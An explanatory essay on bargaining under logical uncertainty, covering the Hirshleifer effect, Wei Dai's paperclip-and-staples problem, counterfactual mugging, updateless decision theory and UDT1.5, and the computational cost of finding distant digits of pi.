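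How the digit is picked can make the two cases hard to tell apart. In the same discussion, a commenter imagined using a quantum event to pick a number from 1 to 84 and then checking the digit of pi in that position. Exactly 42 of the first 84 digits of pi are odd, counting the initial 3. An agent who finds an odd digit therefore has counterparts in other branches who find an even one, although they would all agree on the digit at any given position. The commenter concluded that the agent should cooperate. The position varies between branches and is a physical fact, so the case is really a coin toss that uses pi as a lookup table.

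### What the agents can still trade

A clue that falls short of an answer reduces the gain from sharing risk without removing it. Suppose that both agents give "odd" a credence of p. Ana's claim to the warehouse gives her an expected utility of 10p, which makes it worth 100p² certain units to her, and Ben's is worth 100(1 − p)² to him. Since the warehouse contains 100 units, the gain from pooling is

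100 − 100p² − 100(1 − p)² = 200p(1 − p).

The agents' combined gain from trading is 50 units when p is one half, 32 when p is 0.8, about 2 when p is 0.99, and zero when both agents are certain. If a clue raises p to 0.8 and they trade at fair odds, Ana takes 80 units and Ben takes 20, and both prefer this to not trading. But if they had known beforehand that such a clue was coming, and that it was equally likely to favour either of them, each would have valued their prospects the same as a guaranteed 45 units. The clue therefore lowers the value of each agent's prospects by 5 units, compared with 25 for the full answer.

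Partial information can even help people insure. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, weigh the Hirshleifer effect against the Blackwell effect, the gain from making better decisions with more information. Gottardi and Rahi construct an example with both effects. Two agents face two independent risks, so there are four possible states, but they have only two assets to trade, too few to insure fully against both risks. If they learn the outcome of one risk, they can no longer insure against it, but only two states remain possible, so two assets are enough to insure fully against the other risk. Whether they are better or worse off depends on which risk they learn about. Ana and Ben would face this trade-off if their property depended on two digits and they could write only a few kinds of contract.

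Public knowledge is also useful when it changes what people make. Hirshleifer extends his corn example by letting each person plant one unit of present corn to get two and a half more next year, but only in the state they choose to plant for, good or bad. Without news, everyone plants for the bad state, when corn will be scarce. If they learn in time that the good state is coming, they plant for that instead and nobody wastes any corn. If everyone learned that a fast way to factor large numbers existed, the two encryption companies could no longer insure each other against it, but their customers could replace the insecure product before somebody broke into their systems. Hardly anyone would make anything differently after learning the parity of a remote digit of pi, so almost nothing would offset the loss of risk-sharing.

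Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, work out when the benefits of information outweigh its harms. Each person in their model owns some capital, such as a machine, whose productivity is uncertain, and nobody can write a contract that depends on that productivity. If productivity stays unknown, people can sell their own capital at a price based on its average productivity and buy small amounts of everyone else's, which removes most of the risk. If it becomes public, this trade stops, but people can choose how much to work knowing how productive their capital is. They find that publication makes people worse off on average when they would gain more from trading capital than from adjusting their work. Even then, each person would use the information once it was public.

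Ana and Ben can also still bargain over anything that doesn't depend on the digit. Ana may want Ben to repair the warehouse, and can pay him out of her 100 units. Their joint project still needs both of them, and once they know that the digit is odd, they have a guaranteed gain of 8 units to divide instead of an expected gain of 6. Nash's rule then gives them the same shares they would have received for an odd digit under the agreement they could have made before learning it.

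## Should an agent honour a deal it would have made before it knew the digit?

If Ana and Ben signed an enforceable contract while the digit was unknown, Ana has to hand over her 10 units when it turns out to be odd. It is harder to say what she should do if they signed nothing, perhaps because they hadn't met yet. Ben can point out that she would have accepted the deal if he had offered it in time, and ask her to act as if she had accepted it. Wei Dai built his problem around a request like this.

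### Paperclips and staples

The two agents in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* are a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system that cares only about how many paperclips exist, and a staples maximizer, which cares only about staples. Omega, a stock character in decision theory with enormous powers and perfect honesty, computes the millionth digit of pi and makes a universe that depends on the answer. Whoever gets control finds that the universe is better suited to the other's product:

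| Millionth digit | Who gets control | Output if the controller keeps control | Output if the controller hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staples maximizer | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

The digit is odd, so the paperclip maximizer has control. It checks Omega's calculation and gets the same result. The staples maximizer then asks for the universe, arguing that the paperclip maximizer would have wanted them both to precommit to a swap before it knew the digit. Precommitting means binding oneself now to an action one may later have reason not to take.

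The staples maximizer is right that the paperclip maximizer would have wanted the swap before it knew the digit. At a credence of one half, the paperclip maximizer expects ½ × 10^10 paperclips without the swap and ½ × 10^20 with it, which is ten billion times as many. But once it knows that the digit is odd, it gets 10^10 paperclips by keeping control and none by handing it over.

The paperclip maximizer would have wanted the swap at almost any credence. If its credence in "odd" is p, it expects p × 10^10 paperclips without the swap and (1 − p) × 10^20 with it, so it prefers the swap unless its credence in "even" is below about one in ten billion. Even if a clue made "odd" 99% likely, it would expect about a hundred million times as many paperclips from the swap. The gain disappears only when the agent is nearly certain of "odd", as in the warehouse example of the Hirshleifer effect.

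In the discussion under the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the two agents face a prisoner's dilemma before they know the digit. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, cooperating means being disposed to hand over control. If both agents would hand it over, each expects 5 × 10^19 of its own product, and if neither would, each expects 5 × 10^9. If only one would, the other expects slightly more than 5 × 10^19 and leaves it with nothing. So not knowing the digit gives the agents a reason to make a binding agreement, but it doesn't make either of them trustworthy.

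### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov had posed a similar problem for a single agent in 2009, first with a coin and then with a digit of pi. In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, Omega asks the agent for $100 if a certain digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Suppose the agent computes the digit and finds that it is odd. Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing in return. Before the agent knew the digit, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

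*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the coin version as one of the basic motivating problems for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before certain information arrived and follows it afterwards. If a coin decides who pays, the agent ignores the result when it chooses its policy, and pays. If a digit decides, we first have to say whether the agent should also ignore the results of its own calculations. An agent that ignores coin tosses but uses every calculation will pay after a coin toss and refuse after computing a digit.

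Such an agent would have to tell empirical ignorance from logical ignorance, which isn't always easy. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a post from 2012, imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. The agent's ignorance of what is in the safe is empirical, yet it needs only a calculation to find out. Nesov replied that the similarity doesn't settle the matter, because an updateless agent can still care about the world where a coin landed the other way, whereas learning a digit can show it that the other world doesn't exist.

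### Writing a successor

Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote that post, argued for paying by considering an AI system that writes its own successor. The successor will have enough computing power to find the millionth digit of pi, but the system itself does not. The system knows that its successor will face counterfactual mugging, and that it will share whatever the successor wins or loses. It only has to decide whether the successor will pay when Omega asks. If the successor will pay, the system wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. If the successor will refuse, the system gets nothing either way. The system is therefore accepting or declining a bet at 100 to 1 on a digit that it thinks is equally likely to be odd or even. Any system that is willing to bet on digits will write a successor that pays, even though the successor will be certain by then that paying gains it nothing.

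Slepnev combined this with a premise that many UDT supporters accept, that a good decision theory should always lead an agent to do what it would have precommitted to doing. If a system would write a successor that pays, it should also pay when its own turn comes, even if it can compute the digit by then. It would need what Slepnev called a logical prior, a set of credences about mathematics that it keeps using even after it has learned the answers. He found this conclusion startling because it seemed to require an agent to accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after it has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4.

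Nesov objected that the system could tell its successor to compute the digit and act on the answer, rather than settle the matter in advance. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so the request reveals the answer, and computing the digit would add nothing to an instruction about how to respond. Nesov accepted this and concluded that the instruction should be to refuse, since it applies only when the $10,000 doesn't exist. Slepnev at first thought that this defeated his argument, then changed his mind.

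I think he was right to change it, at least for the successor. The system writing the instruction isn't yet in any of the cases the instruction covers, and it can only use its current credences. For all it knows, the digit is even, and an instruction to refuse would cost it $10,000.

Slepnev's premise is easier to doubt. The story of the successor doesn't show that an agent must pay if it never had the chance to bind itself. Such an agent could reject the premise and still be consistent, because it could foresee that it would refuse to pay, make no plans that rely on the $10,000, and then refuse. It would be poorer, on average, than an agent that pays. A defender of paying may reply that this average is what matters, but the average includes the case in which the digit is even, and the defender would still have to explain why that case should count once the agent has computed the digit.

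The best answer is that a decision theory is meant to guide choices that haven't come up yet. People who design an agent, or who decide what kind of agent to become, don't know which digits it will meet, so the even case matters to them. An agent that can change its own program is in the same position for every digit it hasn't computed. It would change itself into an agent that pays, so its designers might as well build it that way from the start. This is a good argument for building agents that pay, but a weaker one for the claim that an agent built differently is making a mistake if it refuses to pay once it knows the digit.

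Wei Dai also asked whether the paperclip maximizer should have refused the swap even before it knew the digit, if the staples maximizer's request is unjustified. It should have accepted, because a binding agreement made before the agents know the digit is an ordinary deal with a large expected gain. An agent can sign such a deal whether or not it believes in honouring deals it never signed.

### A loser with nothing to offer

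Nesov's first response to the paperclip problem was that the winner should keep everything. He argued that if the two agents coordinate, they should use all the knowledge they share at the time of the decision, and by then they both know the digit. The staples maximizer has nothing of value to offer, so there is nothing to negotiate.

Wei Dai asked Nesov to imagine that Omega had explained the set-up before anyone could compute the digit, and had let the paperclip maximizer replace itself with an agent that would later hand over control. He asked what decision theory would refuse such an offer. Nesov admitted that he was confused. It seemed wrong to him that learning the digit should make both agents worse off in expectation, whatever the digit turned out to be. He suggested treating the problem as coordination among four agents: the winner and loser who exist, and the winner and loser who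 would have existed if the digit had been even. They would set aside everything they didn't all know, including the digit and who had won, agree on a policy, and only then take that knowledge into account again.

Nesov later returned to his original view, arguing that only a paperclip maximizer that has lost can receive the 10^20 paperclips, and only the winner can provide them. A winner that doesn't know it has won may cooperate because it might turn out to be the loser. A winner that knows it has won can't receive the prize, and the loser has no leverage over it. This knowledge strengthens the winner's position at the loser's expense, so it isn't surprising that the loser's prize disappears. Nesov withdrew this too in an edit.

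Once the digit is known, the loser has no leverage over the winner. This explains why an informed winner will feel no pressure to pay, and it describes well how two agents who can't bind themselves will behave. It is also consistent with the case for paying, whose supporters claim that the winner would have wanted, before learning the digit, to be an agent that pays.

Slepnev's other argument in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* is that an agent that expects to meet many Omegas, each using a different digit, does better if it always pays. About half of all logical coins land each way, so over 1,000 muggings the agent would pay $100 about 500 times and receive $10,000 about 500 times, a net gain of about $4.95 million. An agent that always refuses gets nothing. This argument doesn't rely on impossible worlds, because some of the digits really are even and the agent receives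 the money in the actual world.

Nesov replied that an agent that shares all possible universes at once is solving a different problem, because in each universe considered alone, a winner does best by keeping everything. The two eventually agreed that an agent should cooperate only to the extent that it can't isolate this encounter from the others, and that anyone who poses the problem should state its scope.

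The averaging argument has other limits. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supported it by imagining a vast number of universes where the paperclip and staples maximizers swap roles about half the time. But the commenter also pointed out that if an agent's goal is paperclips minus staples, its gain in one universe may exactly cancel the gain of an agent with the opposite goal in another. The argument also assumes that the agent's goal has nothing to do with the digit. If an agent wanted to produce pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd, its role would not be reversed as neatly in other universes.

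How Omega picks the facts also matters. In the comments on Abram Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), one reader considered an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and offers a reward if they are true. An agent shouldn't pay such an Omega, even if it can't tell whether any particular statement is true. Demski gave the example of an Omega that wants $10 in the real world in return for $1 million in a world that the agent thought incredibly unlikely from the start, and called this Omega "a cheapskate not worth dealing with". He allowed that an agent might pay even when the statement was obviously absurd, if it knew that Omega was as likely to select a true statement as a false one.

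### How much should an agent pretend not to know?

Wei Dai asked whether an agent that should act as though it didn't know the millionth digit of pi should also act as though it didn't know the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that set aside everything it knew about mathematics couldn't work out what Omega was offering.

Commenters on both of the 2012 posts replied that the agent should go back no further than the moment it could first have made a commitment. No agent capable of making a deal was ever unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2, so no such agent would have agreed to pay if it does. But an agent might have been able to make binding commitments long before it could compute the millionth digit. One commenter suggested that the starting point for an AI system is what its programmers knew when they wrote it. If they were unsure of the digit, the system may act as if it were unsure too.

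This rule gives a definite but odd answer. If two teams build otherwise identical systems, but one team happens to have looked up the millionth digit beforehand, their systems would have different obligations to the same staples maximizer, even though the systems' abilities and the offer are the same.

Another difficulty arises when the agent learns gradually. Demski asked what an agent should do if the mugging depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Many quick tests give some evidence about this, and he saw no clear point at which the agent should stop applying them and choose its policy.

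Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it is not prime and pays $10,000 if it is, on the usual condition. Paying is a good policy only if the agent's credence that the number is prime is above 1 in 101, or about 0.99%. About 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime, or 0.43%, so an agent that knows only the number's length should choose a policy of refusing. If it then sees that the last digit is 7, it can rule out divisibility by 2 and by 5, which raises its credence to about 1.1%, so it should choose to pay. If it next adds up the digits and finds that the number is divisible by 3, it knows that the number isn't prime and should choose to refuse. The right policy changes twice in a few seconds of easy work, and the idea of being updateless doesn't specify when to fix it.

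This difficulty is less serious for a digit of pi. Without a known shortcut, an agent's credence stays near one half until it completes the computation, so almost any earlier stopping point leads to the same policy.

### What would you do if you had verified a falsehood?

Omega's offer depends on what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. In a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, jacobt argued that this may have no meaning. In his version, Omega asks for $1,000 if the millionth digit is even, and if it is odd, pays $1 million to an agent that would have paid after verifying that it was even. But the digit is odd, and an agent that checked it correctly would find that out, so there is nothing the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. Omega could lie to an agent that doesn't check, or we could imagine that the agent's calculation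 malfunctioned, but then we would be asking different questions, about how the agent behaves when somebody deceives it or when it can't trust its own mind.

A reply in the same discussion relied on the length of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" both have proofs, because a false assumption implies everything, but the proofs can differ in length. If the agent's program contains a simple instruction to pay whenever Omega asks, one can prove that it pays by reading a few lines of code. To prove that it refuses, one must compute the digit, show that it is odd, and derive the refusal from the contradiction. The rule is to accept the conclusion with the much shorter proof, so Omega would treat the agent as one that pays.

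The rule works only if the digit is hard to compute compared with the agent's behaviour. Another commenter asked why an agent should lose money because the parity of a digit has a very short proof and the agent can't arrange for its own payment to have a shorter one. Somebody answered that perhaps a logical coin is suitable only if it is harder to settle than simple statements about the agent. This condition would also rule out 1 + 1 = 2, whose proof is shorter than any proof of what an agent does.

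Even with a remote digit, Omega's answer may depend on details of the agent's program that make no difference to what the agent actually does. Suppose one agent computes the digit with a single labelled procedure, and another computes it in several disguised ways and compares the results. Omega can imagine the first agent's procedure giving a different answer and work out what that agent would do. With the second agent, Omega may change one calculation and miss the others, so the agent would notice the disagreement and act differently from the first. The two agents might then receive different amounts of money even though they would always behave identically in reality.

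We can pose the problem without asking what anyone would do after proving a falsehood. Suppose that nobody can compute a certain digit on Monday but everybody will be able to on Friday. On Monday, Ben estimates how likely Ana is to pay him 1 unit on Friday if the digit is odd, and binds himself to pay her 10 units with that probability if it is even. If Ben can see that Ana will certainly pay, the arrangement is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 units to her. If he can see that she will refuse, it is worth nothing. Ben makes his forecast before he knows whether the digit is odd or even, so its meaning is clear, which answers jacobt's objection. The original dilemma remains, because on Friday Ana must still decide whether to pay, when she knows the digit and can no longer affect the forecast.

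Wei Dai thought that his own problem escaped the objection for a different reason. Stating counterfactual mugging requires specifying how Omega works out the agent's imaginary choice, whereas stating the paperclip problem requires only the two universes and the two agents. A solution must then explain, among other things, how the staples maximizer would judge the paperclip maximizer if the staples maximizer had control. Slepnev was unsure. The swap is fair only if the staples maximizer would have returned the favour, so somebody must eventually specify what it would have done.

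### UDT1.5

In September 2013 Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, where he and the researcher Paul Christiano developed most of the ideas in his *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. They wanted an algorithm that would pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi but would still compute the digit before accepting a straight bet on it. An agent that refused to calculate would have to bet without knowing the digit, but one that used everything it calculated would refuse to pay in the mugging.

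The first attempt was to build a probability distribution over mathematical theories, some of them inconsistent. One starts with an empty theory and adds axioms one at a time, choosing at random between each axiom and its negation, and checks only that the result has no short proof of a contradiction. But the process can get stuck, because adding the next axiom and adding its negation may both give a short proof of a contradiction.

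Their second attempt gave each theory a quality between 0 and 1, defined as the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen test of consistency. "If A, then B" would count as true if the best theory containing both A and B was as good as the best theory containing A. This definition gives bad answers when the standard axioms leave a question open. For instance, Peano arithmetic, the usual system of axioms for the whole numbers, can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency. Under the definition, those axioms would imply both that they are consistent and that they are not.

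The third attempt went back to the length of proofs, but used it to assign probabilities instead of picking a single winner. It generates proofs at random, with short proofs more likely than long ones, and discards the invalid ones. Each remaining proof leads from an assumption, such as "the agent pays", to a conclusion, such as "the agent ends up with $10,000". The probability of an outcome given an action is the total probability of the proofs that lead from that action to that outcome, divided by the total probability of the proofs that lead from that action to any outcome.

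Suppose each extra line halves the probability of a proof. If a straightforward proof that paying leads to a gain has 20 lines, and a proof of some absurd result has 30, the first is 1,024 times as likely as the second and gets about 99.9% of the weight. Proofs of absurd results typically simulate the whole agent, show that it doesn't take an action, and then derive anything from the assumption that it does. These proofs are usually long, so they get little weight.

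The same method works for an inconsistent theory, as long as its contradiction takes a long time to find. Slepnev's example is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even. A second theory could instead add the axiom that the digit is odd. One of the two is inconsistent, but an agent that hasn't computed the digit can give each a weight of one half and combine the probabilities they produce. These weights over theories are the logical prior that Slepnev had been looking for.

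An agent that used the weights to choose an action would still handle a straight bet badly. Suppose a bet pays $12 if the digit is odd and costs $10 if it is even. Accepting has an expected value of ½ × 12 − ½ × 10 = $1, so the agent would accept without computing the digit. It would do better to compute the digit and accept only if it is odd. Wei Dai had proposed an algorithm called UDT2 that chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an action directly. Slepnev borrowed this idea for UDT1.5, while allowing that the new algorithm might be wrong. The agent looks for the program with the highest expected value under its weights, runs it, and does whatever it returns.

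The table shows how this works, leaving out the resources needed for computing. In the mugging, Omega again asks for $100 if the digit is odd.

| Offer | Program | Result if odd | Result if even | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bet | Accept | +$12 | −$10 | +$1 |
| Straight bet | Compute the digit, accept if it is odd | +$12 | $0 | +$6 |
| Mugging | Pay when Omega asks | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
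| Mugging | Compute the digit, refuse if it is odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In a straight bet, the program that computes the digit does well under both theories. In the theory where the digit is odd, a short proof shows that the program will find an odd digit and accept, and in the theory where it is even, an equally short proof shows that it will decline. The agent can therefore see that computing is better without knowing which theory is correct. In the mugging, a program that computes the digit saves $100 under one theory but loses $10,000 under the other, because Omega can tell that it would have refused. So the agent runs the program that pays, and it pays even if it computes the digit for some other purpose.

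UDT1.5 shows that the two kinds of behaviour are compatible, which was not obvious beforehand, but it doesn't show where the weights should come from. Slepnev claimed only that the algorithm gives the right answers with a suitable prior, and a prior that gave any weight to theories in which 1 + 1 isn't 2 would raise Wei Dai's question again. Nesov had raised a more basic objection to logical priors in 2012. He argued that agents care about things and that mathematical statements only describe things, so a prior over statements can't specify what an agent should value. UDT1.5 only partly answers this objection. Its payoffs come from a program that represents the world, but its weights apply to theories, and the agent gives half the weight to the even-digit theory even though that theory describes no such world.

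### Later doubts and defences

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguished two kinds of cases that people had often treated together. In cases he called all-upside, ignoring information benefits the agent in the very situation it is in. His example was Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which an agent can work out what a weaker predictor has forecast about it, and does worse if it reasons from that knowledge. He called counterfactual mugging mixed-upside, because any gain from paying goes to other possible versions of the agent, which the agent no longer believes exist. Whether paying has a higher expected value then depends on the agent's initial credences.

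Demski thought that theories could handle all-upside cases fairly objectively, because an agent can recognise the better strategy without knowing how likely each possibility is. He thought mixed-upside cases would need "messiness and compromise". One commenter objected that a compromise wouldn't last, because an AI system won't keep a theory under which it should switch to a different one. Under ordinary expected-utility theory, an agent that can modify itself today into one that will pay tomorrow should do so. Demski answered that full updatelessness may be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case researchers may have to look for another way to get the benefits of consistency.

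The same commenter then tried to work out the digit case exactly. In the model, the agent considers only short proofs. Omega considers medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent completely, and finding the digit takes a long proof. The agent adds up what it would get for each value of the digit and chooses the action with the higher total. A short proof shows that paying gives −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if Omega rewarded the agent anyway, for a total of $10,000. That would require a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit comes out against it. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses, and combining the two would give a medium-length proof of the digit's value. By assumption no such proof exists, so the agent pays.

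The commenter then pointed out a flaw in the model, which is that the agent doesn't know that the digit takes a long time to compute. It can't rule out that it will find the answer soon, in which case Omega might reward every agent, whatever it does. It pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Demski suggested that an agent using logical induction could reasonably guess, from experience or cryptographic assumptions, that a particular digit is hard to compute. The commenter agreed that this might work, and proposed that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor and then run it. The successor would compute the digit for a straight bet and pay in the mugging, as with UDT1.5. Demski replied that a logical inductor's early credences can be very bad, so the agent might commit itself to a terrible policy if it chose too soon. If it waited too long, it would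 learn the digit and refuse to pay.

This trade-off is the most serious objection to honouring unsigned deals in general. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and decide in advance how each discovery will affect its actions. But it bases that decision on its beliefs at the time, and if those were badly wrong about mathematics, it may follow a foolish policy for ever. Some people would therefore let an agent use everything it calculates and be updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent would lose money to Omega whenever a digit decided the payment, unless it bound itself beforehand. I think this is an acceptable drawback, because signing contracts before computing is much easier than finding the right set of beliefs on which to base a permanent policy.

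On the other side, Demski and colleagues argue formally that an updateless agent has no reason to change itself. They say that an agent's properties tile if the agent has no motive to alter them later. Their theorem covers UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent uses its original credences to choose, in a single step, a complete policy for all possible observations. The theorem also assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that behaves in the same way without it. The two have the same expected value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

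The proof is valid but, as Demski and colleagues admit, "not very satisfying". The agent makes every decision at the outset, so no later version of it has to reason about what to do, and a realistic agent couldn't compute so much at once. They also prove a result for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, but only by assuming that the agent's separate decisions never work against one another. They call their results mathematical sketches.

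The theorem does not settle Ana's problem, because it holds for any initial credences. An agent that began with a credence of one half in each parity will pay, one that was certain from the start that the digit was odd will refuse, and neither will want to change. The theorem therefore supports being updateless but does not specify which calculations should come before the prior and which after. Its assumption about outward behaviour may also fail when a digit replaces the coin, because Omega's payment can depend on how the agent thinks, as it did for the agent that computed the digit in disguise.

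### How could either side know that the other would reciprocate?

In the paperclip problem, handing over control makes sense only if the staples maximizer would have done the same, a condition set by several commenters on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One would transfer control only if sure that the staples maximizer would do so with their positions reversed, and added that no human could convince them of this, because they couldn't know that the human reasoned as they did. Wei Dai's post doesn't state that the two agents reason in the same way, but another commenter took this as implied, since there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm.

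If the two agents do reason identically, the staples maximizer doesn't need to make its request. The paperclip maximizer should hand over control as soon as it discovers, whether from Omega or from its own study of cosmology, that its universe is better suited to staples. The commenter who pointed this out found it counterintuitive, but distrusted the intuition because it comes from dealing with humans, whose reasoning we can't inspect.

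Being willing to reciprocate isn't quite enough either. The other side's payment must depend on one's own. In the deal between Ana and Ben, she pays 10 units if the digit is odd and he pays 30 if it is even. Let a be her credence that Ben would pay if she is the kind of agent who pays, and b her credence that he would pay even if she isn't. Before she knows the digit, being an agent who pays is worth

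½ × 30 × (a − b) − ½ × 10

units to her. This is positive only if a − b is more than one third. Suppose she thinks that Ben is generous and would pay with a probability of 0.9 if she pays and 0.7 if she doesn't. The difference is 0.2, so she should refuse, although he would very probably pay. In the mugging, the difference need only be above 1%, and in Wei Dai's problem above one in ten billion, because the possible gains are so much larger than the losses. These thresholds apply only to an agent that accepts the case for paying. An agent who counts only the world it is in won't pay whatever the other side would have done.

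Ana has little reason to trust Ben's word that he would have paid her, because the digit is odd, he owns nothing, and he would collect 10 units for a promise he will never have to keep. If he is a program, she could read his code and check whether, when the digit is even, it pays her if and only if she would pay him when the digit is odd. Ben would need to read her program as well, or his payment couldn't depend on it. She would also have to know that the program she read is the one that would have been running if the digit had been even, which she can't check directly.

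She could also watch what Ben does with other digits. If they make the same deal about 100 different digits, about 50 will be even, and she will see whether he pays her when they are. Overall, she can expect to pay about 500 units and receive about 1,500. If Ben stops paying, she can stop too. His record is better evidence than any claim about an impossible world, but repeating the deal also gives her an ordinary reason to pay on the odd digits, because she wants the arrangement to continue. With a single digit, no contract, and no way to inspect Ben's program, her only evidence is his request, and she should keep her 10 units.

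## What does it cost to compute the digit, and when is it worth paying?

Ana and Ben can trade on a digit only while neither of them has computed it, so their chance of a deal depends on how hard it is to compute. The millionth digit of pi takes very little computation. By any known method, the digit in position 10^(10^10) would take more computation than the observable universe can have done since it began. In between are digits that an agent could compute but might not, because the answer would be worth less to it than the resources needed to find it.

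### Computing all the digits

The usual way to find a digit of pi is to compute every digit up to it. Record attempts use a series that David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in the 1980s, in which each term adds about 14 correct decimal digits. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, computing n digits takes work proportional to n(log n)³, so ten times as many digits take somewhat more than ten times the work.

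The technology website StorageReview set the current record of 314 trillion digits of pi in November 2025. One server with 384 processor cores ran for 110 days and used 4,305 kilowatt-hours. At its peak the calculation filled 1.6 million gigabytes of disk space, about five bytes per digit. *Can π generate itself?* (2026) describes the main bottleneck as the speed of memory and disks rather than of arithmetic. The run used Alexander Yee's program y-cruncher, and Yee's website *y-cruncher* still listed it as the pi record in October 2026. On a recent desktop computer, the same program computes the first 25 million digits in about a fifth of a second.

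The 314 trillion digits are publicly available in 628 files of about 206 gigabytes each. Anyone who trusts the files can get a digit by downloading one of them instead of running a server for months.

### Reaching one distant digit

For centuries, according to *Parallel Integer Relation Detection*, mathematicians assumed that there was no shortcut to a single digit. Then Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1997), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, showed how to reach a distant digit without computing any of the earlier ones. Their method works in binary and in hexadecimal, the base-16 system whose digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. It uses a formula they found by guesswork and computer search:

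π = Σ (1/16^k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

In hexadecimal, pi begins 3.243F. Suppose we want the third digit after the point. Multiplying pi by 16² moves the point two places, so the digit we want comes right after it. We no longer need anything before the point, so we can discard whole numbers wherever they appear in the calculation.

The formula splits into four sums, one for each fraction in the brackets. After the multiplication, the first sum is 256/1 + 16/9 + 1/17 + 1/400 and so on. The first term is a whole number, so we drop it. The second is 1 and 7/9, so we keep 7/9. The later terms shrink quickly, so we need only a few of them. The total is 0.83923. In the same way, the other three sums come to 0.38568, 0.48065 and 0.85717. Four times the first sum, minus twice the second, minus the third and the fourth, is 1.2477. We drop the 1, multiply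 0.2477 by 16 to get 3.96, and take the whole part. The digit is 3, which is odd.

For the millionth digit, the early terms contain powers of 16 with more than a million decimal digits. But we only need each power's remainder after division by a number such as 8k+1, and we can find that by repeated squaring, taking the remainder after every step. This takes fewer than 40 multiplications for each power, and no intermediate number is too big for an ordinary processor. *Distant decimals of π* (2017) describes a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. It uses remainders for the terms before the wanted position, adds a few terms after it, and ignores the rest as too small to matter.

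The number of terms grows in proportion to the position n, the number of multiplications per term grows with log n, and each multiplication takes about (log n)² single-bit operations by the ordinary method. The total is therefore on the order of n(log n)³, no better than computing all the digits. Bailey and colleagues describe their method as very slightly slower than the fastest ones for large n. It saves memory, however, because it only has to store a few numbers at a time, each with about as many digits as n itself. They used it to find the ten-billionth hexadecimal digit on otherwise idle workstations.

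Their method stops a sum early, which leaves a small error, and this can give the wrong digit if a long run of 0s or Fs follows the one wanted. Bailey and colleagues remarked that this doesn't happen in practice. The computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote in *cooks class contains pi* (2009) that their discovery had "shattered the conventional wisdom", but he objected that without a limit on such runs there was no guarantee about the computing resources needed. *Pi is in Log Space* (Yap, 2010) supplied that limit. A very long run of 0s would make pi almost equal to a simple fraction, and number theorists have proved that only a finite number of fractions come that close. Yap used this to build a different algorithm that provably finds the nth binary digit with memory proportional to log n.

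### Decimal digits are harder to isolate

Ana and Ben have been betting on decimal digits, and nobody has a formula of the same form for base 10. Bailey and colleagues report a proof by J. P. Buhler that any formula for pi of this form must use a power of 2, or of its square root, as its base. Formulas of other forms might still work in base 10.

Other methods reach a distant decimal digit with little memory, but they are slower. *On the computation of the n^th decimal digit of various transcendental numbers* (2009) cites an unpublished method by Fabrice Bellard that works in any base and takes on the order of n² steps. Allender, Balaji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Algebraic Numbers, and the Bit-Complexity of Straight-Line Programs*, proved that memory proportional to log n is enough in every base, which answered a question of Yap's. Their result doesn't provide the running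 time close to n that Bailey and colleagues had asked for. In practice, the quick way to get a distant decimal digit is still to compute and store all the digits before it.

A bet therefore has to specify the base. The millionth digit of pi is odd in decimal but even in hexadecimal, where it is 2.

### What the computation would take

Computing the nth digit takes an estimated n × (log₂ n)³ operations, ignoring constant factors that could change the results by ten times or more. This estimate applies to a hexadecimal digit computed on its own and to a decimal digit computed along with all the earlier ones. For the record run, it gives 3.5 × 10^19 operations, which implies that each operation used about 4 × 10^−10 joules.

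Physics allows computers to use far less energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The record run used roughly 150 billion times as much energy per operation. In principle, a computer could release even less heat than Landauer's minimum by not erasing bits. Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that flipping a bit requires energy but doesn't require wasting it.

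Lloyd instead derives a limit on speed. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum number of operations a system can perform each second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd used the energy of all the matter in the observable universe, and the universe's age, to calculate that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations, on about 10^90 bits.

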